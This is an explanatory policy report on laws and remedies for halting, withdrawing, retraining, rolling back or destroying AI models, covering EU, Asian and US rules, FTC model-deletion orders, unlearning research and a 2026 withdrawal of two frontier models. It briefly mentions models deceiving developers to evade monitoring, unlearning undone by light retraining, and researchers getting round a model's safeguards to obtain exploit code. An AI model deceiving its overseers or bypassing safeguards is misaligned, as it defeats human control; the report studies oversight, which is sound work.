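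The assumption that a regulator is equally slow under every rule is doubtful. A developer losing money while it waits for approval will send evidence, hire lawyers and demand an answer, but the people a dangerous system might harm often don't know that a decision is pending. Suppose this pressure raises the chance of a timely approval decision to 90%. The loss from inaction under "release only if approved" then falls from 5.6 to 0.8, well below the 4.2 for "release unless stopped", even though only 20% of systems are bad. The developer also usually knows more about its model than the regulator does, and an approval rule gives it a reason to share that knowledge.

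Pressure can also lead the regulator to approve dangerous systems. Approving half of them would add a loss of 0.5 × 0.2 × 30 = 3 and raise the total to 3.8. Approving two-thirds would raise it to 4.8, and "release unless stopped" would again be the better rule. The case for requiring approval therefore depends on whether officials can refuse a determined applicant, as well as on how dangerous the systems are.

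These averages also treat both kinds of mistake as temporary. A regulator can approve a safe model next month, but it cannot recover model weights that a developer published while the application awaited review. Approval in advance is therefore easier to justify for publishing weights than for hosted access, which the developer can cut off later. A deadline can undermine such a rule. If the law treats silence after 60 days as consent and the regulator has too few staff to review applications in time, developers can in effect release models unless the regulator stops them. If chip licences expired unless renewed, the developer would instead be the one to lose out when nobody acted.

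The law could set a fallback between full operation and a complete stop. When a halt expired, the developer could be allowed to serve existing customers under monitoring, or to offer only the previous version of the model, until someone made a further decision. Hospitals and businesses that depended on the system would keep some service, and the developer would still have a reason to seek full permission. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, a default of 40 or 60 would also weaken the threat available to whoever drafted the next proposal. The regulator would have to choose the limited service in advance and check that it was safe, which may be impossible if the older version has the same fault.

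## Which laws already allow an AI system to be halted or withdrawn?

Default rules for halts matter only where a law allows someone to order a halt or requires someone to carry one out. By December 2026, the European Union, Vietnam, South Korea and China had enacted AI laws that permit or require someone to halt a model, system or service. In the United States, the nearest equivalent is a California rule about missing content labels. Most of these powers apply only after a breach or incident, and the European duty to build a stop function does not take effect until December 2027.

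### Europe's stop function and the companies that must use it

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest design rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or are built into regulated products like medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work. For example, a company that sells recruitment software is a provider, and an employer that uses it to sift applications is a deployer.

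Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the deployer's staff can halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or something similar. The Act does not define a safe state. A recruitment tool is presumably in a safe state once it stops ranking people, but an agent that stops halfway through a series of payments may not be. The article gives the button to the people the deployer assigns to oversee the system, and no public authority has the power to press it.

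Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the national authority and the provider or distributor. Perez notes that the provider writes those instructions and that deployers cannot inspect the model, so they have little independent evidence of danger. The suspension applies only to that deployer, so if one hospital stops using a diagnostic system, other hospitals can continue using it.

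If a provider has reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. This duty depends on a breach, so it does not oblige a provider to disable a system that meets every requirement but turns out to be dangerous.

The duty can also fall on a company poorly placed to carry it out. Under Article 25, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider, even if the original developer still runs the underlying model. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, is meant to reduce this problem. It requires the original developer to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless the developer had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.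 These duties help the new provider show that the system complies with the Act, but they do not require the developer to stop the model at the new provider's request.

### What European authorities can order

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities, which police the safety of products on sale. Under Article 79, if an authority finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaches the Act, it must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days, or sooner if the authority sets a shorter deadline. If the company does too little, the authority must itself restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. If the Commission then finds the measure justified, Article 81 requires every member state to restrict the system. Article 80 covers systems that a provider has wrongly classified as not high-risk.

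Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still poses a risk. The authority must require the company to eliminate that risk. Article 83 covers formal faults, such as missing technical documentation or a missing CE mark, the label a manufacturer uses to declare that its product meets EU rules. If the fault persists, the authority must restrict or ban sale of the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

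These articles mainly govern what companies may sell, but recall under the Act includes disabling a system in use, so an authority can also order the company to switch off a running system.

The Omnibus moved some of this work to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act. It is now solely responsible for most systems like ChatGPT that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and policing. The AI Office has all the powers of a national authority, including withdrawal and recall. It can also inspect premises and order a company to keep the data and documents needed to judge whether it has complied.

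A company that defies a corrective order from the AI Office faces a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. But the AI Office may be slow to start, because it has up to four months to answer when a national authority suspects a breach and asks it to step in.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Frontier models come under a separate part of the Act because a general-purpose model is a component of many systems rather than a system with one use. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that does not comply risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In Perez's survey of AI governance instruments, Article 93 is the only binding provision for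 halting a general-purpose model itself.

Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may require measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not repeat that condition and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article sets a looser test for withdrawal than for milder measures. A provider that challenged a withdrawal would probably ask the EU courts to read the clause more strictly.

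The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request. If the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Most of the relevant providers have also signed a voluntary code of practice, in which they promise to hold back, withdraw or recall a model if they themselves judge its systemic risks unacceptable. These risks include humans losing the ability to shut the model down.

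If a provider still refused to withdraw a model, Article 93 would not let the Commission order a cloud company to turn off the servers, so the Commission would rely mainly on the fine. The daily penalties that the Omnibus created for AI systems could eventually exceed that fine. At the maximum rate, they would reach 3% of annual turnover after about 219 days and keep rising.

The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as its first choice, and says it may use its formal powers, which include Article 93, where those dialogues are not enough. No withdrawal or recall under Article 93 appears to have become public by September 2026. The power may still influence providers, because one that knows the Commission could use it may agree to change a model in a confidential dialogue.

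### What applies now and what Europe postponed

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports. Articles 79 to 83 began to apply on the same day. But the Omnibus delayed the sections of the Act containing Articles 14, 20 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union blamed the delay on unfinished technical standards and on countries that were late in setting up supervisory arrangements.

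The postponed sections also contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so Articles 82 and 83 seem to have little practical effect before December 2027, even though they formally apply. Article 79 is more useful in the meantime, because authorities can use it against breaches of rules already in force, such as the Act's bans on certain practices. From 2 December 2026, those bans cover certain AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. An authority should now be able to have a "nudification" app withdrawn, but it can't yet require a recruitment tool to have a stop function.

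Some high-risk systems may never need a stop button. A system already on the market when the postponed rules take effect will be subject to the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A company could start selling a recruitment tool in November 2027, leave its design largely unchanged and never add a stop button. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

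### Vietnam, Korea and China

Under Article 12 of Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by repairing, temporarily suspending or recalling the system, and must notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment "when necessary". Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority can generally impose its own measures only after the company fails to deal with the problem, but Vietnam's law has no such condition.

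Perez considers this the most complete allocation of responsibility for stopping AI in any national law he examined. Its weakness is that Article 12 would probably not apply to a model that showed dangerous abilities in testing but had not yet caused a serious incident. A separate transitional rule lets the authorities act on risk alone against systems already running when the law took effect.

Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, user or provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

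But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. A company without one might argue that this gives it good cause to refuse. The law also spreads the power across the whole central government without naming a lead agency, and Perez doubts it could work in a real emergency.

Korea's newer AI law, the Framework Act on AI, took effect in January 2026 and does not fill the gap. The science minister may investigate a suspected breach of the law's safety duties and then order the company to end or correct it. Ending the breach might mean taking a service offline, but the minister must first find that the company broke the law. The Act mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research on how to build it.

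China's rules mainly control content and services. The Interim Measures of 2023 require providers of generative AI to stop producing and transmitting illegal content as soon as they discover it. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the circumstances are serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. Under rules that followed in July 2026, a provider of human-like AI services, such as chatbot companions, must limit a service's functions or stop offering it if the provider discovers a major security threat, and must keep the relevant records. Regulators can also suspend new registrations and, if the provider still refuses to make corrections, shut the service down. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, even where someone's life or health has suffered, which is small by European standards.

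If the developer runs the only copy of a model, an order to stop the service can achieve nearly as much as an order to stop the system. The public loses access, though the developer may keep using the model internally. An order to stop a service achieves much less when the model is open-weight.

It is unclear whether Vietnamese, Korean or Chinese officials have used any of these powers. The English versions of the Vietnamese and Chinese texts are unofficial translations, so arguments that depend on a single word need caution.

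### The powers compared

| Provision | Who may or must act | Trigger | What the measure affects | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Deployer's overseer | Overseer's judgement | Running high-risk system | Not stated |
| EU, Article 26(5) (from December 2027) | Deployer | Reason to think normal use is risky | Deployer's own use | Not stated |
| EU, Article 20 (from December 2027) | Provider | Reason to think the system breaks the Act | System on sale or in use | Compliance, by implication |
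| EU, Article 79 | National authority or AI Office | Risk and a breach | System on sale, or in use through recall | Compliance, by implication |
| EU, Article 82 | National authority or AI Office | Risk despite compliance | High-risk system | Removal of the risk, by implication |
| EU, Article 83 | National authority or AI Office | Persistent formal fault | High-risk system | Correction of the fault, by implication |
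| EU, Article 93 | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | General-purpose model | Not stated |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Developer, provider or state agency | Serious incident | AI system | Not stated, but an agency may require reassessment |
| Korea, Informatization Act, Article 60 | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Running system or service | Not stated |
| Korea, AI Act, Article 40 | Science minister | Breach found by investigation | Whatever causes the breach | End of the breach, by implication |
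| China, 2023 measures | Provider or regulators | Illegal content, refusal to correct or serious circumstances | Content or service | Not stated |
| China, 2026 measures | Provider or regulators | Major security threat or refusal to correct | Service | Not stated |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Provider, with enforcement in court | Customer disables content labels | That customer's use | Not stated |

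None of these laws specifies who must approve a restart or what evidence that person would need. This matters less when a system is halted because of a breach, since the company at least knows what to correct. But a Korean company that shut down a system to prevent imminent harm might have broken no rule, so it would have nothing to correct and no procedure for showing that the danger had passed. Vietnam can require a reassessment, which is the closest any of these laws comes to a restart test, but Article 12 does not make the system's return depend on the result.

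### What American law lacks

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and to an office in New York's financial regulator within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

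Neither law specifies what the recipient must do with the report or gives the recipient power to halt the model. A developer whose model had deceived it could leave the model running and still meet its duty to report, as long as it reported the deception on time.

State legislators have considered stronger measures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington policy institute, notes that a shutdown requirement was among the most controversial parts of a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. None of the newer texts in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes one. Illinois has approved mandatory evaluations by outside experts, which could produce better evidence for a halt but would not authorise anyone to order it. Twelve states have also passed laws requiring operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal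 thoughts to crisis services, but these laws do not require operators to end the conversation.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, is the only American law that Perez counts as a binding stop provision. It requires developers to include disclosures in AI-generated content that identify its origin. If a developer learns that a business customer has altered the system so that it can no longer include these disclosures, the developer must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours, and the customer must stop using the system. State or local government lawyers can enforce this in court. Everyone else can keep using the system, even if it is dangerous in other ways.

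President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 in June 2026, directing officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The order also divides AI security tasks among five senior officials without putting any of them in charge.

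The disclaimer prevents officials from treating section 3 as a source of compulsory powers, but does not affect their powers under other laws. A week after the order, the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. None of the five officials assigned tasks by the order was involved. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is voluntary. It recommends internal controls and outside audits, and it also adds no power to halt a system.

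### Seven of forty

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law, Korea's two framework acts, China's measures of 2023 and 2026, and California's AI Transparency Act. In his reading, only the requirements in the EU Act, Vietnam's law and Korea's older act apply to a system in operation, while the others apply to a service or a particular use. No instrument in force covers the servers, chips or power supply that an agent runs on, which are three of the six places where he thinks someone could halt it.

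Perez counts a provision if it lets someone order an interruption of a system or service, or obliges someone to carry one out or make it possible. Suspending a single user's account does not count. An order to end a violation counts if obeying it might require the company to stop providing the system, which is how Korea's newer act qualifies. He includes laws that are not yet in force, but leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and bans on particular outputs, such as deepfakes.

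Of the forty instruments, twelve are international instruments, technical standards or corporate commitments, and thirteen are similar state laws on companion chatbots. Excluding the twelve and counting the chatbot laws as one leaves sixteen national and regional instruments. Seven of these (44%) contain a binding stop requirement, compared with 17.5% of the original forty. But two of the seven are weak examples, because California's provision concerns labels and Korea's newer act never mentions stopping a running system as a remedy.

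The legal texts support most of Perez's readings, but not all. He finds only two triggers that depend on risk and not on the regulated company's own judgement, one in Korea and one in Vietnam's transitional rule. He groups Article 82 of the EU Act with provisions that require a breach, but it applies when an authority finds that a system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, so it belongs with the other two. His table also limits the European authorities' powers to a system's availability on the market, although he acknowledges elsewhere that recall reaches further. On Korea, he writes at one point that an agency head may send a shutdown request to another agency, but the text he reproduces mentions only those who develop, use or provide the technology, so an agency would be covered only if it did one of those things.

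He thinks three laws reach a running system, but only Vietnam's and Korea's do so through provisions that already apply. He bases his classification of the EU AI Act on its stop function and the deployer's duty to suspend, which have been postponed and will not apply for another year.

The survey also covers little of what governments can do under general law, which it was not designed to measure. In Perez's separate study of AI incidents, courts were responsible for 41 of the 241 cases in which somebody stopped a system, and 28 of those 41 rested on public law. In 2019, for example, an Australian federal court set aside a debt that the government had calculated with an automated system. Judges in such cases rely on ordinary legal rights and limits on official power, so they can act without an AI statute, but only once somebody has brought a claim.

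## Can the law order a model to be retrained, rolled back or destroyed?

American consumer-protection officials have required companies to destroy AI models under older laws, rather than an AI statute, that prohibit deceiving customers, treating them unfairly and collecting children's data without a parent's consent. Retraining has a weaker legal basis. Chinese rules name it as one way to correct a generative model, while other laws require "corrective" action that might include it. None of the AI laws compared earlier names rollback as a remedy, so a company's freedom to restore an earlier version depends mainly on the rules about changing a product already on the market.

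### Destroying models built on unlawful data

A 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, required Everalbum, a Californian company that ran a photo storage app called Ever, to delete any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Everalbum also had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent. The FTC had accused the company of deceiving users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos from closed accounts despite promising to delete them. According to the FTC, Everalbum extracted millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with public datasets and used the results to develop facial recognition services that it sold to businesses.

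If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept the product it had built from them. *Position* (2026), a paper on unlawful training data, explains that training spreads the influence of the data across a model's parameters, so a company that deletes only the source files keeps most of what it gained. Lawyers call an order to destroy the algorithms as well "algorithmic disgorgement". Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared this remedy to making a company give up money earned by deceptive marketing (quoted in Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*, 2021).

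| Company | Legal basis | Models it had to destroy | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Ban on deceptive practices | Those developed with Ever users' photos | 90 days |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | Those developed with children's data | 90 days |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Ban on unfair practices | Those derived from images of customers | 45 days |

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo paid a $1.5 million penalty over a weight-loss app they offered to children. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC never alleged that they had trained a model on the children's data. The order did not identify such a model either, so the companies may have had none to destroy. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022)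 describes the requirement to destroy models as a far-reaching condition that the agency had used before.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition in its shops. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), it also had to find the outside organisations, other than government bodies, that had received the images or models and tell them to delete their copies. The order banned it from using facial recognition in its shops and on its retail websites for five years. After that, Rite Aid may use it only if it has scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate, tests the system before deployment and at least once a year, and stops using it if serious risks to customers remain. These restart conditions are more detailed than anything in the AI laws compared earlier, although Rite Aid largely judges for itself whether it has met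 them.

All three companies settled, so these cases don't show whether the FTC could have imposed the same terms on a company that contested them. Two weeks before the FTC finalized the Everalbum order, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency seek injunctions, does not let it recover money for consumers. A developer might argue that destroying a valuable model is a similar penalty. The FTC could reply that keeping the model continues the unlawful use of the data.

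The remedy would also suit frontier models poorly. Each order covers models built "in whole or in part" from the data, in those or nearly the same words. Everalbum could replace a facial recognition model fairly cheaply, but a developer that had trained a frontier model on billions of documents could lose the whole model because of one unlawful source. A judge would probably ask whether that was proportionate. The remedy would not cover a dangerous model trained entirely on lawful data unless the developer had deceived or unfairly harmed consumers.

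Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a company has complied. Perez points out that copying weights is quick and that further training can make a derived model hard to recognise. The Everalbum and Rite Aid orders therefore rely on a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. According to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*, Everalbum said it had already deleted the data and algorithms, and the FTC promised to publish a report on the company's compliance. Perez thinks an agency that supervises a company over several years can check such claims better than a court that issues a single order.

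The FTC has since become more reluctant to demand deletion. In January 2025, it completed an order requiring Gravy Analytics, a location-data broker, to delete old location data and products made from it, but later that year it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing company. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) interprets this as a sign that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair, as it did in the Rite Aid case. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures". *FTC's Meador Eyeing Platform Design In Kids' Safety Reviews* (Grande, 2026) reports that he still thought the agency could use extreme remedies when necessary.

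Clarifai, a facial recognition company, deleted its models in spring 2026 although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. It had received about three million photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014, without users' knowledge. OkCupid's settlement with the FTC carried no financial penalty, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), and some Democrats complained that it was too weak. The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, and told a congresswoman's office nine days later that it had also deleted the models. Public pressure apparently led Clarifai to do what the earlier orders had required of other companies, but only twelve years after it received the photos.

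### Ordering a company to retrain

Article 14 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem through measures "such as model optimization training", and report to the regulator. A draft published in April 2023 would have given providers three months to prevent the model from generating the same content again. The final version dropped both the deadline and the explicit requirement to prevent a recurrence.

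The words "such as" also leave the provider a choice, so it might be able to comply by filtering the model's output, which is cheaper than retraining and leaves the weights unchanged. The duty concerns illegal content, so a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities would not trigger it until the model produced something unlawful.

In Europe, an order under Article 79 of the AI Act or a Commission request under Article 93 could lead a company to retrain a model, but the company would normally choose the method. Car regulation works similarly. In 2023, the US road safety regulator oversaw a recall of about two million Teslas. Perez notes that Tesla carried it out through a software update and every car stayed on the road. The classifier that preceded Fable 5's return in 2026 likewise changed the safeguards around the model.

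### Whether retraining removes a capability

A regulator that orders retraining needs to know whether the model has lost a dangerous capability or merely stopped displaying it. Deeb and Roger tested this for unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied unlearning to a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of them and asked about the others, which could not be guessed from the first group. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy, so most of the knowledge had remained in the weights.

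Two papers published in 2025 found similar weaknesses. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues tested leading unlearning methods against eleven kinds of attack, six of which altered the model's weights or internal activity. Sixteen steps of further training, each a single round of adjustments to the weights, were enough to undo the unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues stored the weights at lower precision, as companies routinely do to save memory, without retraining the models. Where the unlearning method was designed to keep the model useful, models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before this change and 83% after it.

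Two other approaches did better, though both require training a largely new model. Lee, Foote and colleagues, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), first applied unlearning to a model and then trained a heavily scrambled copy to imitate its answers. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, and needed 60–80% as much computing power. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed material related to biological threats from the training data. Their models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material, but could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt.

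These experiments used models much smaller than frontier models, and tests of factual recall may not predict the results for a broader skill such as hacking. Still, the results suggest that an order to retrain should specify how evaluators will test the retrained model, including by trying to restore the capability. The standard could depend on how people get access to the model. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and controls any further training, suppressing a capability may be enough for a time. Once someone publishes or steals the weights, anyone with modest skill can try the sixteen steps.

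### When a changed or restored version needs new approval

Approval rules can delay a repair if each new version needs another review. In the US, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has since December 2022 allowed medical-device manufacturers to seek approval for changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the specified changes without another application. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes, set out how they will be developed and tested, and assess their risks. The maker of a tool that reads X-rays could, for example, get permission in advance to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided the retrained tool met a stated level of accuracy.

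Section 515C does not specifically address rolling back to an earlier version. If the plan lists a rollback as the response to a failed update, the manufacturer can carry it out under the plan. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply. For devices cleared because they resemble an existing one, FDA guidance from 2017 says that a software change made solely to return a device to its most recently cleared specification probably needs no new clearance. That statement does not cover a return to a version cleared before that one.

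Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. If the system continues to learn after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider planned at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. The Act's definition gives a similar result for other systems, because a change is substantial only if the provider did not plan it at the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

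Restoring the version that the provider originally assessed would therefore usually not be a substantial modification, even if the restoration was unplanned. It might be one if the old version had a fault that breached the Act, or if the provider had since adapted the system to a new use. These rules will matter in practice from December 2027. For most high-risk uses the provider carries out the assessment itself, so even if a new assessment were required, the provider would not necessarily have to wait for an official.

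General-purpose models don't need prior approval, so a developer can roll one back without permission. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat later training by the original developer as part of the same model's life, which suggests that returning to an earlier checkpoint would not create a new model. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a safeguard takes far less than that, so compute is a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous.

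A legislature could require every change plan to name a tested earlier version that the company may restore at once. The company would need to keep that version secure and compatible with its current software. Otherwise, restoring it might bring back a vulnerability that engineers had since fixed.

### Deleting a model that someone may need later

Deletion ends an unlawful use permanently, but it also destroys a version that a later rollback or inquiry may need. In May 2026, researchers could no longer have tested whether Clarifai's deleted models misidentified some groups more often than others. An order to destroy a model can therefore conflict with a voluntary promise to preserve its weights, such as Anthropic's.

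Courts already face this conflict. In 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and asked the court to order the destruction of models that incorporated its articles. In May 2025, a judge in the same case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of chats that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI said that it stored these logs separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open them. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. The Rite Aid order required deletion "unless prohibited by law", so a legal duty to preserve evidence would have taken priority.

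| Arrangement | What remains possible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed retention by the developer | Quick rollback and testing, if officials permit it | The company that broke the law still holds the model |
| Custody by a third party | Independent testing, and slower rollback | The custodian needs strong security and expertise |
| Deletion after a delay | Both, until the deadline | Evidence may turn out to matter after the deadline |

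Sealed retention suits a case where users may need the old version back within hours. The developer would take the model off its servers, encrypt the weights and record each time anyone opened them. A court could hold part of the decryption key to limit the developer's temptation to use the weights. Custody by a third party fits a serious breach better, because the developer could not secretly resume using that copy. To reproduce the model's behaviour, the custodian would need the weights, the software that ran the model, the system prompt and the relevant logs.

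A copy of a model is worth keeping for as long as the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance in the first year that investigators or users will need the copy, and that this chance halves each year. Having the copy when it is needed would be worth 100, in arbitrary units. The chance of theft is 1% a year, and a theft would do 300 units of harm. Ignoring storage costs, the expected benefit is 10 in the first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, while the expected harm is 3 each year. The custodian should therefore delete the copy after two years.

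If the model were dangerous enough for a theft to cause a loss of 3,000, the expected loss would be 30 a year, and immediate deletion would be better. A custodian that cut the chance of theft to 0.1% would bring the expected loss back to 3 a year and make two years' retention worthwhile again. The people whose faces or messages trained the model may still object on privacy grounds to any retention, however secure. A court could partly meet that objection by ordering the source data deleted at once and keeping only the weights, although the weights can reveal some of that data.

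When the deadline comes, destroying every copy of the decryption key makes the sealed copy unreadable. Officials can witness the key's destruction more easily than they can search a company's servers, but it does not prove that no other copy exists. Before deletion, the custodian could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from the whole file. Investigators who later found a suspicious model could use the fingerprint to recognise an exact copy, but even one more step of training would change the code.

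## What have actual halts shown about authority, evidence and restarting?

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 required a licence before any foreign national could use two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, nobody could use them. The order did not require Anthropic to retrain, roll back or destroy anything. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls against a specific frontier model. The government revealed little of its evidence. Older halts in aviation and oil drilling left fuller records, and Perez's study of AI incidents shows what was missing when nobody stopped a harmful system.

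### Nineteen days in June

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement; Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the department |
| 18 June | Four members of the House ask for the evidence and the criteria for lifting the order |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
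| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers. These smaller AI systems detect risky requests, such as those about hacking, and divert them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Soon after the release, the government learnt that Amazon researchers had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

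Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 pm on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

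The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government could choose who used it. In a letter seen by Axios (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on 26 June for a list of organisations and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. He withdrew the remaining controls four days later. By then Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

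### What rests on documents and what on Anthropic's word

Bloomberg, not the government, published the June 12 letter four days later, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Its wording and the laws it cites are therefore well established, although Perez still describes the legal basis as unstated. Reporters also saw the June 26 and June 30 letters.

Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, based on Bloomberg's copy of his letter, reports that he did not explain why they were necessary. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, based on a copy seen by Reuters, reports that he cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would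 obtain the models. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick stated the conclusion that the regulation requires but not the facts behind it.

Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic also said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, which gives Anthropic some support.

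David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a different account. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks thought the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. He claimed that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

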